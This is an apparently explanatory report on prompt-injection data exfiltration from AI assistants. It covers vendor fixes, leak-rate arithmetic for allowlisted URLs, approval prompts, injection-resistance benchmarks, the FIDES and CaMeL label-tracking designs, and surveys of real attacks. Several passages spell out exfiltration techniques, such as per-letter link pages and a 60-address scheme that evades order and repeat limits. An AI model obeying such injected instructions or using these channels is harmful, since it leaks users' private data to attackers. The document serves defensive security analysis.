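Anthropic's page-opening tool for Claude follows a similar principle without a crawler. When the company introduced the tool in September 2025, Claude could open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as those from the user or a web search, and not addresses it had composed itself. Software outside the model enforces this limit, so if Claude follows an instruction to add private text to an address, the request fails.

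The original rule had an exception for links on pages that Claude had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul, a researcher, had exploited it. Paul's website offered one link per letter, and each link led to a page with another set of links. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following these links. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and removed the exception. Claude can now follow a link with this tool only if the address also came from the user or a search. This makes the tool less useful for research, because people usually read the web by following links.

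Developers who build products on Claude get a weaker version of this protection. Willison pointed out in 2025 that they often paste outside text, such as an email, into the user's part of the conversation, and the tool treats every URL there as approved. Developers can also limit the tool to an allowlist of domains. Anthropic advises them to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data.

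### What leaks through a restricted channel

Paul and Radware both used a weakness that no list of permitted addresses can remove completely. As with images at fixed addresses, each choice among n permitted addresses conveys up to log₂ n bits, so a secret of S bits needs

k = S ÷ log₂ n loads, rounded up.

With 64 addresses, each load reveals log₂ 64 = 6 bits. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or about 19.9 bits, so four loads are enough to reveal it. The nine images that passed OpenAI's first check could have revealed the code in seven loads.

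An attacker can get such a set of addresses by publishing pages and waiting for the crawler to index them. Rehberger notes that anyone with a fairly large blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, and that an attacker could prepare thousands. With 1,000 pages, two page loads are enough to send the six-digit code, one for the first three digits and one for the last three.

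With only 64 fixed image addresses, sending the 12,000 bits that fit in one freely written address would take 2,000 loads, which a user or a monitoring system has a good chance of noticing. A check on exact addresses therefore does a lot to protect Maria's long payroll file but rather little to protect her short login code.

Vendors can also limit how the assistant uses the permitted addresses. Rehberger proposed capping the number of images in each answer, and later proposed preventing repeat visits to the same address within a session, either by refusing them or by reusing a stored copy of the page. Requests may also arrive out of order, which makes it harder for an attacker to reassemble the text. For a six-digit code and 64 addresses, these limits have the following effects:

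- If the assistant can't load an address twice, four loads in a known order still allow 64 × 63 × 62 × 61 ≈ 15.2 million sequences, which is more than enough.
- If the order is also lost, the attacker learns only which four addresses the assistant loaded. There are 635,376 such sets, slightly too few, so the attacker needs a fifth load.
- If the assistant can load only one address, about 15,625 codes remain possible. An attacker with five guesses at the login page then has a 1 in 3,125 chance.

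Limits on order and repetition thus add only one load to the attack. An attacker can avoid both limits with a simple scheme of 60 addresses, one for each digit in each of the code's six positions. Six loads then reveal the whole code, in any order and with no repeats. Paul's site also avoided both limits if each step led to a new address and Claude had to open one page to reach the next.

Only the cap on the total number of loads works, and it has to carry over from one answer to the next. If it resets with each answer, the attacker can collect another 6 bits from the next one. A login code will probably expire before all of it leaks, but a password stays valid and can leak over several days. A cap of one or two loads would also make a research assistant nearly useless, so it suits a chat window that occasionally displays a picture better than an agent that reads the web.

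Microsoft describes an even smaller leak, in which an attacker who can observe whether an assistant used a particular tool learns one bit. Twenty such signals could carry the login code without a web address.

### Asking the user first

An approval prompt can cover any channel, including the emails and file sharing that address checks don't. It works only if the assistant asks at the right moment and the user can tell from the prompt what data will be sent.

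Some assistants could leak data before asking the user for approval, or without asking at all. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in early 2025, usually asked before it submitted a form. Rehberger built a page that sent text to its server as Operator typed it, so a private email address leaked before Operator submitted the form. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. The email could contain an image loaded from an outside server, and opening the email could send the attacker a download link for one of the user's files.

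Gemini lists the calendar events it is about to delete, which users can check at a glance. ChatGPT's warning about an unverified link is harder to judge. ChatGPT displays the address, warns that the link may share data from the conversation with another site, and lets the user copy or open it. Maria would notice her colleagues' names and salaries in the address if they were in plain text, but probably not if they were encoded in base64, which looks like the meaningless codes in many ordinary web addresses. If the attacker used one indexed page per digit, ChatGPT would have no reason to warn her.

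The warning also appears for harmless links. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a car-search link that contains the user's city. The link sends the city to another company, which the user may well want. The page also says that some site owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, and that ChatGPT asks for approval of every link to those sites. Regular users of such a site will see the warning repeatedly.

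OpenAI itself says that this sort of friction "can train people to click through prompts without thinking", and Rehberger expects many people to turn approval requests off. Neither gives figures, but both claims are plausible. If Maria sees 200 warnings about harmless links for every one about a malicious link, she will have been right to click "open" about 200 times before the malicious one appears. OpenAI's index helps because it limits the warning to addresses that nobody has published.

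Microsoft accepts that requiring user approval makes a product less pleasant to use but considers it very effective against exfiltration. This claim is most convincing for rare actions with a clear recipient, such as sending an email from Outlook. An agent that opens fifty pages for one report can't sensibly ask the user to approve each one.

### Keeping text out of retrieval

In July 2026 Microsoft began quarantining emails that appear to contain injected instructions. Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), a notice to administrators, says the protection is on by default for customers with the more expensive versions of its Defender email filter. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) says Defender treats these emails as high-confidence phishing and stops them before they reach the mailbox, so Copilot can't retrieve them.

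If the filter detects the malicious email, it prevents a leak through any channel. Otherwise, the email enters the mailbox like any other. The filter can also hide a genuine message by mistake, such as a security newsletter that quotes an example attack. Cato reported its ReLeak attacks, which also began with an email, a few weeks after Microsoft introduced the filter. Cato may have run its tests earlier or on accounts without the filter, so the report doesn't prove that the filter missed the attacks.

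Google filters later, when the user asks Gemini a question. If only one of several emails contains malicious instructions, Gemini can leave it out and answer from the rest. The user may see a notice that Google has blocked something. This disrupts the user less than quarantine, because they can still read the excluded email.

Microsoft also lets administrators label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them. If a payroll file is labelled this way, a prompt injection in a stranger's email couldn't make Copilot summarise it, but Copilot couldn't summarise it for payroll staff either.

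### How long the fixes took

The table gives the time from the first report to the vendor's fix in the main cases with known dates. Where the only known date for a fix is the vendor's later confirmation, the time is a maximum.

| Case | Channel | Fix | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Image | CSP with four approved addresses | At most 10 weeks |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Image | Address check, in the web version only | 8 months |
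| Azure AI Playground, 2023 | Image | Change to the Markdown so that images don't load | 7 weeks |
| Google Bard, 2023 | Image, to a program on Google's domain | Probably a filter | 1 month |
| GitHub Copilot Chat, 2024 | Image | Block on images, at least from untrusted domains | At most 15 weeks |
| Slack AI, 2024 | Link | Not published | 6 days |
| LeChat, 2024 | Image | No outside images | 4 days |
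| EchoLeak, 2025 | Image, through Teams | Not published | 4 to 5 months |
| ShadowLeak, 2025 | Web request | Allowlist of addresses | About 7 weeks |
| ForcedLeak, 2025 | Image, to an expired domain | Domain recovered, output addresses checked | 6 weeks |
| Reprompt, 2026 | Web request | Not published | About 5 months |
| Copilot's web-page preview, 2026 | Font | Not published | 20 weeks |
| RovoBlast, 2026 | Web request | Links no longer run a prompt | 8 months |
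| CoSnitch, 2026 | Web request | Not published | About 8 months |
| ReLeak, 2026 | Image, through Bing | Not published | 12 to 16 weeks |
| ReLeak, 2026 | Link in a saved file | Not published | 12 to 15 weeks |
| ReLeak, 2026 | Code that Copilot ran | Not published | 4 to 7 weeks |
| Grok, 2026 | Web request | None known | Still open after 12 weeks |

A quick fix can also be thorough. Mistral closed the channel in four days by turning off external images, while OpenAI took eight months to produce a check that still let some letters through. Slack released a patch in six days but never said what it did, so its speed is harder to interpret.

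Microsoft was among the first vendors to fix the image flaw in 2023, but most of its Copilot fixes since 2025 have taken three months or more. This may be partly because a fix has to work in many places. Rehberger counts more than 80 products named Copilot, with different tools and security policies. Microsoft rarely publishes what it changed, so customers can't tell whether a patch closed a relay or only blocked one route to it.

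The table makes vendors look somewhat better than they are, because a report that a vendor closes without a fix has no fix date. Microsoft and Google each closed a report from Checkmarx this way.

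## Designs that limit where private data can go

Most of the vendors' fixes close one channel at a time. Two broader approaches try to protect every channel at once. One is to make the model better at resisting injected instructions, or to add a detector that catches them first. The other is to have ordinary software track private data and block any action that would send it to an outsider, since attackers will sometimes fool the model.

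### Training models to resist injections

If a model ignores a stranger's instructions, the attack fails whichever channel it would have used, including channels the vendor didn't know about. Resistance also prevents harms that involve no leak, such as a false summary, and users keep all their features. No other defence offers all of this, which helps explain why developers put so much effort into training models to resist.

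That effort has produced large improvements. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, then used the injections it wrote to train GPT-5.6. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one type of attack, which uses fake model reasoning, worked more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Ye and colleagues had found a closely related weakness, in which models treated outside text as their own reasoning because of its style.

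Developers publish injection tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Sol on 7 October 2026, and Cross (2026) reports the headline figure in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The table compares that figure with earlier results from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), VentureBeat, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

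| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, one attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 | Indirect injections | 2.94% to 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Test by the security company Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
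| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injections | 2.87% | Cross |

The success of attacks on Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the task. None succeeded while it was coding, but about one in six did while it was operating a computer. Even with no successes in the 129 browsing scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3 percent if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks.

Newer models aren't always better at blocking prompt injections. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Mythos 5 had become worse at it. Anthropic disclosed the decline in the system card, but the researchers complain that it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline.

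### Attackers who adapt

A test with a fixed set of attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is, because real attackers change their wording when an attempt fails. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers for themselves.

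Four of the results compare directly with earlier ones:

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed or weaker attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can tell the user's request from outside content | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
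| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text distracts a model from a secret task | Near zero | Every case tested |

StruQ, another defence based on training, also failed in every case tested. Of the four detectors, three let through more than 90 percent of the adaptive attacks and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71 percent. MELON, which runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for the same actions, failed 76 percent of the time, and 95 percent when the attacker knew how it worked.

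Nasr and colleagues also held a competition in which more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting alone. In a selected set of cases, participants collectively beat the defence every time, while an automated search beat it 69 percent of the time. Automated attackers have since improved. IT Brief UK reports that in a later test, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human participants.

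These results count against the defences, but they don't measure how often an attack on a real product would succeed. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and in the tests of detectors they could see how confident the detector was after each attempt. A stranger who emails Maria gets no such feedback, but can open an account with the same assistant and practise by sending it emails until one works.

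The tests are also from 2025, and developers have since trained models against adaptive attackers such as GPT-Red. Nasr and colleagues say that this kind of training, which generates new attacks as it runs, is the only kind that has made image-recognition models meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. A low success rate for GPT-Red is therefore good evidence that a model resists GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that it resists an attacker who works differently.

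Detectors are still worth having because they are easy to add and stop some careless attacks. But combining several did not solve the problem in these tests, and a stricter detector also blocks more harmless text. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a detector that rejected them would also reject real notes.

### Why a 1 percent success rate may be too high

Suppose an injection succeeds 1 percent of the time and a stranger makes 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells us nothing about the others, the chance of at least one success is

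1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

To bring this below 1 percent, the vendor would have to cut each attempt's success rate to about 0.01 percent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* similarly describes the 1 percent rate for Anthropic's browser agent as still a meaningful risk.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for one, ten and 100 attempts, which the table compares with what independence would predict:

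| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The gap at 100 attempts suggests that attacks nearly always fail against some targets but quickly succeed against others. In an extreme case, a 1 percent average success rate could mean that attacks always work on one target in a hundred and never work on the rest. A hundred attempts on a single target would then have only a 1 percent chance of success. A vendor can also lower the chance by noticing the first few attempts and blocking the sender.

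Attempts may also fail to be independent in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance with the next attempt. And since a vendor's customers largely use the same model, an email that works on one of them may work on thousands. If one email in a hundred works on everybody, the attacker only has to find that email, so a low average success rate gives customers little protection.

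Whether attempts succeed independently of each other matters little to an attacker who will steal from any company. With a 1 percent average success rate, 10,000 emails to different companies should produce about 100 thefts, whether or not the results are related.

### How data labels work

Even a very good model will sometimes fail, so another approach is to make sure that a failure doesn't expose private data. Information-flow control, an old idea in computer security, does this by labeling data and checking the labels before the data goes anywhere. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to AI agents in a Microsoft design called FIDES.

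The labels work in three steps:

1. When the assistant reads an email or a file, the software around the model labels it with its source and its secrecy. The source label says whether the company trusts whoever could have written it. The secrecy label lists who may read it.
2. When the model produces something new, the software combines the labels of everything the model had in front of it. If any of that text was untrusted, so is the result, and only people who may read all of it may read the result.
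3. Before the assistant sends an email or opens a web page, the software compares the labels with a rule. If the action breaks the rule, the software refuses to carry it out.

The second step is cautious because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model used. Suppose Maria and Daniel, the finance director, may read the payroll file, while Maria, Daniel and Priya, who runs the warehouse, may read the delivery schedule. The readers of anything the model writes from both documents are

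{Maria, Daniel} ∩ {Maria, Daniel, Priya} = {Maria, Daniel}.

The assistant can't send this text to Priya, even if it turns out to contain nothing about pay.

Costa and colleagues describe two rules. The integrity rule allows an important action, such as sending an email, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. The confidentiality rule allows data to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read it. With the confidentiality rule alone, a stranger could still influence the assistant but couldn't receive the salaries. The integrity rule alone would let Maria send the payroll file to an outside accountant, because the request came from her.

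Neither rule depends on recognising an injection. However an attacker rewords an email, its label will still mark it as coming from outside the company. This is the main advantage of labels over training and detectors, and it should hold against attackers who adapt, as long as the labels and rules are correct.

### One email request in FIDES and CaMeL

In the simplest version of this design, once the assistant has read one stranger's email, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, so it can no longer send anything. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

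Suppose Maria asks her assistant to summarise the day's delivery emails and send the summary to Priya. One of the emails is the stranger's notice, with its hidden instructions to send out the staff salaries. The company lets all staff read delivery emails. FIDES would handle the request as follows:

1. The main model reads Maria's request and asks for the delivery emails.
2. The software fetches them, labels them untrusted and stores them under names such as "email 1". The main model sees only the names.
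3. The main model asks a second model to summarise the stored emails. This model reads the stranger's instructions but has no tools, so it can't look up the salaries or send anything. The software stores its summary under another name, with the labels of the emails.
4. The main model asks the software to send the stored summary to Priya.
5. The software checks the rules. The decision to send an email and the choice of Priya both came from Maria, and Priya may read delivery emails, so the software sends the summary.

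The stranger can still spoil the summary, for example by getting the second model to leave it empty. But the main model doesn't read the stranger's instructions unless it opens the stored email, so until then those instructions can't add a search for the payroll file or change the recipient. If the main model does open a stored email, the software labels the rest of the conversation untrusted and blocks the model from sending any email after that.

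CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, also has a second model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as a version of the "Dual LLM" pattern, which Costa and colleagues credit to Willison. The main model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Maria's request, the program would fetch the delivery emails, get a summary of them from the second model and send it to Priya. Ordinary software then runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and checks each use of a tool against the company's rules.

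The program comes from Maria's request, so text from the stranger's notice can appear in the summary but can't add a line to the program. FIDES is more flexible because its main model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which limits an assistant's access to the network as a whole. A sandbox that allows email will let through both Priya's summary and a plausible-looking message containing the salaries. CaMeL can allow the first and block the second because it checks where the contents came from. This check would also have helped with several of the failed allowlists, which checked only where a request was going.

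### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers often test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four settings: a workspace with email and a calendar, a travel agency, a bank and Slack. They paired each user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model.

An ordinary agent allowed 152 successful attacks. A defence that removed tools the task didn't seem to need cut this to 20. FIDES allowed 21 without its rules, so separating the two models was enough to stop most of the attacks. Adding the rules stopped the remaining 21.

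Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with its rules on. Costa and colleagues reached zero by reviewing such cases by hand and excluding those where the software had blocked the action, the rules allowed it, or the attack had only changed some text. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of data theft, though a user might well object to a falsified summary.

They also labelled a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. This gave FIDES accurate labels for every attack in the test, so the result mainly confirms that the rules work when the labels are right. A company would have to decide which data to trust without knowing the attacks in advance.

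#### The tasks lost

The protection was expensive. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

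According to the summary of the FIDES paper, FIDES completes 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent, but that comparison is with a basic agent under the same rules. FIDES completes 50 percent of tasks, compared with about 84 percent for an agent with no protection, which is what most people would otherwise use.

Some of the loss came from mistakes by GPT-4o, which confused the names of stored items or opened untrusted data it didn't need. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than o1, so this part of the loss is probably much smaller now.

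Even a better model can't complete the tasks that the rules are meant to block. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as scheduling a payment. If a stranger could have written the file, the rules have to block the payment. Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks by whether the agent can plan its steps without seeing the untrusted data. It can for about 95 percent of workspace tasks and 90 percent of travel tasks, but only for about 56 percent of banking tasks and 57 percent of Slack tasks. These figures roughly indicate the share of tasks a perfect model could complete under strict rules.

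FIDES can recover some of the rest by letting the main model query the second model about a stored email and accept only a yes or a no. If Maria asks the assistant to add any meeting requests to her calendar, the second model only has to report whether an email contains one, and the software can fill in the details from storage. A stranger could still cause a false calendar entry, but a "yes" is too short to contain instructions. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so the results don't show how many tasks it would recover.

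CaMeL seems to lose less usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that on AgentDojo it was much more secure than Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and removing unneeded tools, with a "comparatively modest" loss of usefulness. The paper is summarizing earlier tests, not replicating them. For either design, AgentDojo provides little evidence of how well people would tolerate the refusals. If an assistant fails at half of what Maria asks, she may switch to one with no protection.

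### What the labels can miss

The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues tested checks the rules only before the assistant uses a tool, and treats the answer to the user as harmless. In a chat window that loads outside images, this would leave open the channel that EchoLeak used. The second model might summarise the stranger's notice together with a private email, and the stranger's instructions could make it put the private text in an image address. The software would display the summary to Maria, who is allowed to read both emails, and her browser would send the text to the stranger. Costa and colleagues note that the software can also check answers, and any assistant that displays images or links needs this check.

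The rules also depend on knowing who can read the data after each action. Labeling actions this way makes the search for channels more systematic, but people can still miss one. A company would probably label a file saved in Maria's own storage as readable only by Maria. In one of the ReLeak attacks, however, Microsoft's background processing opened a link in a saved file and sent the data to an outsider. To label that action correctly, someone would have had to know about the background job.

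Even with perfect labels, an outsider can learn a little about the private data by watching which tools the assistant uses. A stricter rule could prevent this, but Costa and colleagues consider it impractical because it would essentially forbid the assistant from doing anything publicly visible after reading anything secret. This is close to the total isolation that Lampson rejected in 1973.

Another weakness of CaMeL is its use of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that several features of the language make it hard to analyse a program in advance and guarantee where its data will go. One is that an error can send a program down a different path. The paper recommends a simpler language built for security, with limits on loops and only simple conditions. It still rates CaMeL's design as more resilient to new injections than filters that look for suspicious text.

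Companies increasingly use several agents that pass work to each other, which makes labels harder to maintain. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an attacker who hides instructions in a database. One agent reads the database and passes the instructions to another agent in a message. If the message doesn't carry the label, the second agent may treat the attacker's text as if the first agent had written it.

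### Meta's Rule of Two

A company doesn't need label-tracking software to apply the same principle more crudely. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a limit on what any one agent can do. In the version quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
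- it can change things or communicate externally.

This is close to Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers damage that involves no leak, such as deleting files. Meta presents it as a temporary measure until researchers find a way to detect and refuse prompt injections reliably.

The rule is easier to explain and check than a system of labels. An administrator can look at a list of an agent's tools and see whether it has all three properties. But the diagram that Conffab reproduces overstates the rule's protection by marking every pair of properties as "safe". An agent that reads strangers' text and can post messages has no private data to leak, but a stranger could still use it to send spam.

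Applying the rule to each session separately can also fail if the assistant has a memory. In the CoSnitch attack, hidden text on a web page added an instruction to Copilot's memory. If such an instruction took effect in a later session where the assistant had private data and could send messages, that session would still seem to comply with the rule as long as the assistant read nothing from strangers.

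#### The objection that useful assistants need all three

The main difficulty is that the three properties are more or less what people want from an email assistant. Meta's own example, an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, has all three because it reads new mail from various senders, looks through the existing inbox for context and sends replies. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, observes that the agents companies already use often have all three as well.

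According to Samsen Knowledge's *Agents Rule of Two*, Meta's position is that an agent that needs all three must get a person's approval. This is reasonable for a handful of emails a day, since Maria can read each reply before it goes out. An agent that answers hundreds of customers would need too many approvals for this to work.

Few individual tasks need all three properties at once, although the objection is right about assistants as a whole. Email-Bot can summarise strangers' mail without sending anything, and it can send Daniel the payroll file without reading strangers' mail. A company could therefore run these tasks in separate sessions with different permissions. FIDES and CaMeL divide the work more finely by applying their rules to each action, and the assistant as a whole keeps all its abilities.

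Some tasks can't be divided this way. If a customer writes to ask about an unpaid invoice, the assistant has to read an email from outside the company, look up private records and reply to the sender. A confidentiality rule could let it send only that customer's records, provided the company has labelled every record with the right customer. The integrity rule would still block the reply, because the customer's email prompted it. The company would have to relax that rule for replies or have someone approve them.

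### Use in products by late 2026

Label tracking has had less visible use in products than training and detectors. Microsoft published the code for FIDES, and PYMNTS lists the design among the company's defences, along with Spotlighting and Prompt Shields, but neither fact shows that Copilot uses it. The ReLeak attacks suggest that in the summer of 2026 Copilot did not enforce label-based rules on all its output, since an outsider's email could still make it put company data in an image address.

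OpenAI's Safe Url check, which is widely used, also assumes that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, but it doesn't track labels. It is much easier to add to an existing product than FIDES or CaMeL because nobody has to label millions of emails and files. Unlike the confidentiality rule, however, it would not stop an assistant from attaching the payroll file to an email.

Vendors now give companies similar advice. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't show which actions an agent has authority to take. It tells security teams to check whom an agent is acting for and to set limits on its tasks. For Maria's assistant, one such limit could be a fixed list of people who may receive the payroll file, which the mail system would enforce regardless of what the model writes.

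## Evidence of real attacks

EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak became known because researchers reported them to Microsoft, and none has a known victim. Some headlines suggest real attacks. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) is about SearchLeak, and the article's own summary credits the discovery to security researchers. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign", a word usually kept for a series of attacks by criminals or spies, but the "hackers" in its title were Cato's researchers.

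### Who said that nobody had used the flaws

In a statement to Fortune (2025), Microsoft thanked Aim for reporting EchoLeak "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". Microsoft also said it had found no malicious use of SearchLeak. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no reports of active exploitation, but it cites a news article and offers no evidence of its own. Cato gave a similar assurance about ReLeak, which news sites repeated.

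Microsoft was in the best position to know whether anyone had used these attacks, because most of them sent data through its servers. It would still have to separate the attackers' requests from a huge number of ordinary link previews and image searches, and it doesn't seem to have said how far back its records go. Aim, Varonis and Cato could see only their own tests and perhaps their customers' systems.

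Microsoft's customers could see only part of an attack. ThaiCERT advises administrators to look for Copilot links with unusual search text and for abnormal connections to Bing's image service. Checking links could work well for SearchLeak, because the attacker's instructions were in the link, but it wouldn't help with EchoLeak or ReLeak, which began with an email.

### Thefts that come close

No one seems to have publicly confirmed a case of a criminal stealing data through an office assistant such as Copilot. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026) says that prompt injection of any kind had only a handful of attested victims by May 2026. Darktrace sells email security, so it had no reason to understate the number.

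The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that attackers injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations, to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. This shows that criminals already try to use victims' own AI tools against them. But such commands can send data out directly, without using the assistant's output, and CrowdStrike doesn't say that any data left through an assistant's images, links or messages. The figure is also a count of the organisations affected rather than of successful thefts.

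Other cases involve money. According to ThreatCluster's *Prompt Injection Attacks Surge, Targeting AI Systems in 2025*, an AI-controlled cryptocurrency wallet lost $175,000 to prompt injection in May 2026. This is weak evidence because software compiled the timeline from news reports. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Attacks aimed at money may be appearing first because a payment gives the attacker an immediate profit, whereas someone who steals emails still has to find something valuable in them and use or sell it.

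Incident databases don't clearly establish whether real attacks have occurred. OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* classes the Slack AI flaw as a plausible future harm, because Slack patched it before any documented damage. The same database classes the GitHub Copilot Chat flaw as having directly led to harm, although only researchers are known to have used it. An AI wrote the explanation in the Slack entry, so any total based on such entries would need to be checked by hand.

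### Injected instructions on live websites

Several groups have looked for the attackers' instructions instead of the victims:

| Survey | Where it searched | Injections found | Aimed at stealing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus two services that scan the internet | 15,387 | 13 |
| Google | Monthly web snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages | Not published | "A small number" |
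| Unit 42 | Its company's own monitoring data | 12 described, total not published | 1 of the 12 |
| Forcepoint | Its own monitoring data | 10 described | At least 1 |

The most detailed study is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). It searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. This search and two scanning services together produced 31,206 matches, about half of which were harmless, such as tutorials on prompt injection.

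Of the 15,387 confirmed injections, 13 were attempts to extract data. Nine of these were meant to make the model reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which normally contains nothing about the user. The other four were meant to obtain secrets. Most of the confirmed injections came from the websites' own operators, and many were meant to confuse, detect or turn away programs that collect text from the web.

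Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8 percent, among smaller models that received a page as plain text. When the models also received the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 percent. The instructions were mostly crude, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models would comply with an attack that someone has refined against one product, as Radware did with ShadowLeak.

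In April 2026 Google published a survey based on the same archive. Google searched for common phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. The survey showed one attempt at data theft, which was a website author's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the exfiltration prompts that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale.

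Reported detections of malicious injections were 32 percent higher in February 2026 than in November 2025. This increase is hard to interpret without a starting number, since the count could have risen from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The malicious category also includes instructions to delete files, so data theft may not have risen.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases of prompt injection. Only one sought sensitive information, through a visible notice at the foot of a personal website addressed to readers who work at a company. In Unit 42's chart of attackers' aims, the most common is irrelevant output, at 28.6 percent, and data theft is too rare to be shown separately. Unit 42 writes that attackers are "actively" weaponising injection, but it knows of no confirmed success against a working review system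 for its main example, a scam advertisement with instructions for AI reviewers to approve it.

Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten injections on live sites, including an attempt to steal API keys. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, a Forcepoint researcher calls a browser AI that can only summarise "low-risk", but the risk depends on how the browser displays the summary. In 2023, Bing Chat leaked private text just by including an image in its answer.

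At least three of these surveys relied on stock phrases to find their first matches. The EchoLeak email got past a classifier that Microsoft had built to catch such attacks, so a list of phrases would probably have missed it too. Targeted attacks are also unlikely to appear on public web pages. Someone who wants Maria's payroll file would send her an email, and Common Crawl doesn't contain private email. The low counts are therefore good evidence that criminals weren't scattering crude data-theft instructions across the web, but they show little about more careful attacks.

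### Emails and criminal forums

Evidence of attacks by email is anecdotal because outsiders can't survey other people's mail. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* describes a phishing email with hidden text that resembled a prompt. The text seemed designed to confuse the AI tools that security teams use to sort suspicious messages, not to steal data, though the researcher who found it wasn't certain of this. Microsoft could provide much better evidence because it has quarantined emails with suspected injections since July 2026. A count of those emails, with an estimate of the false alarms, would be more informative about the threat to Copilot than any survey of web pages.

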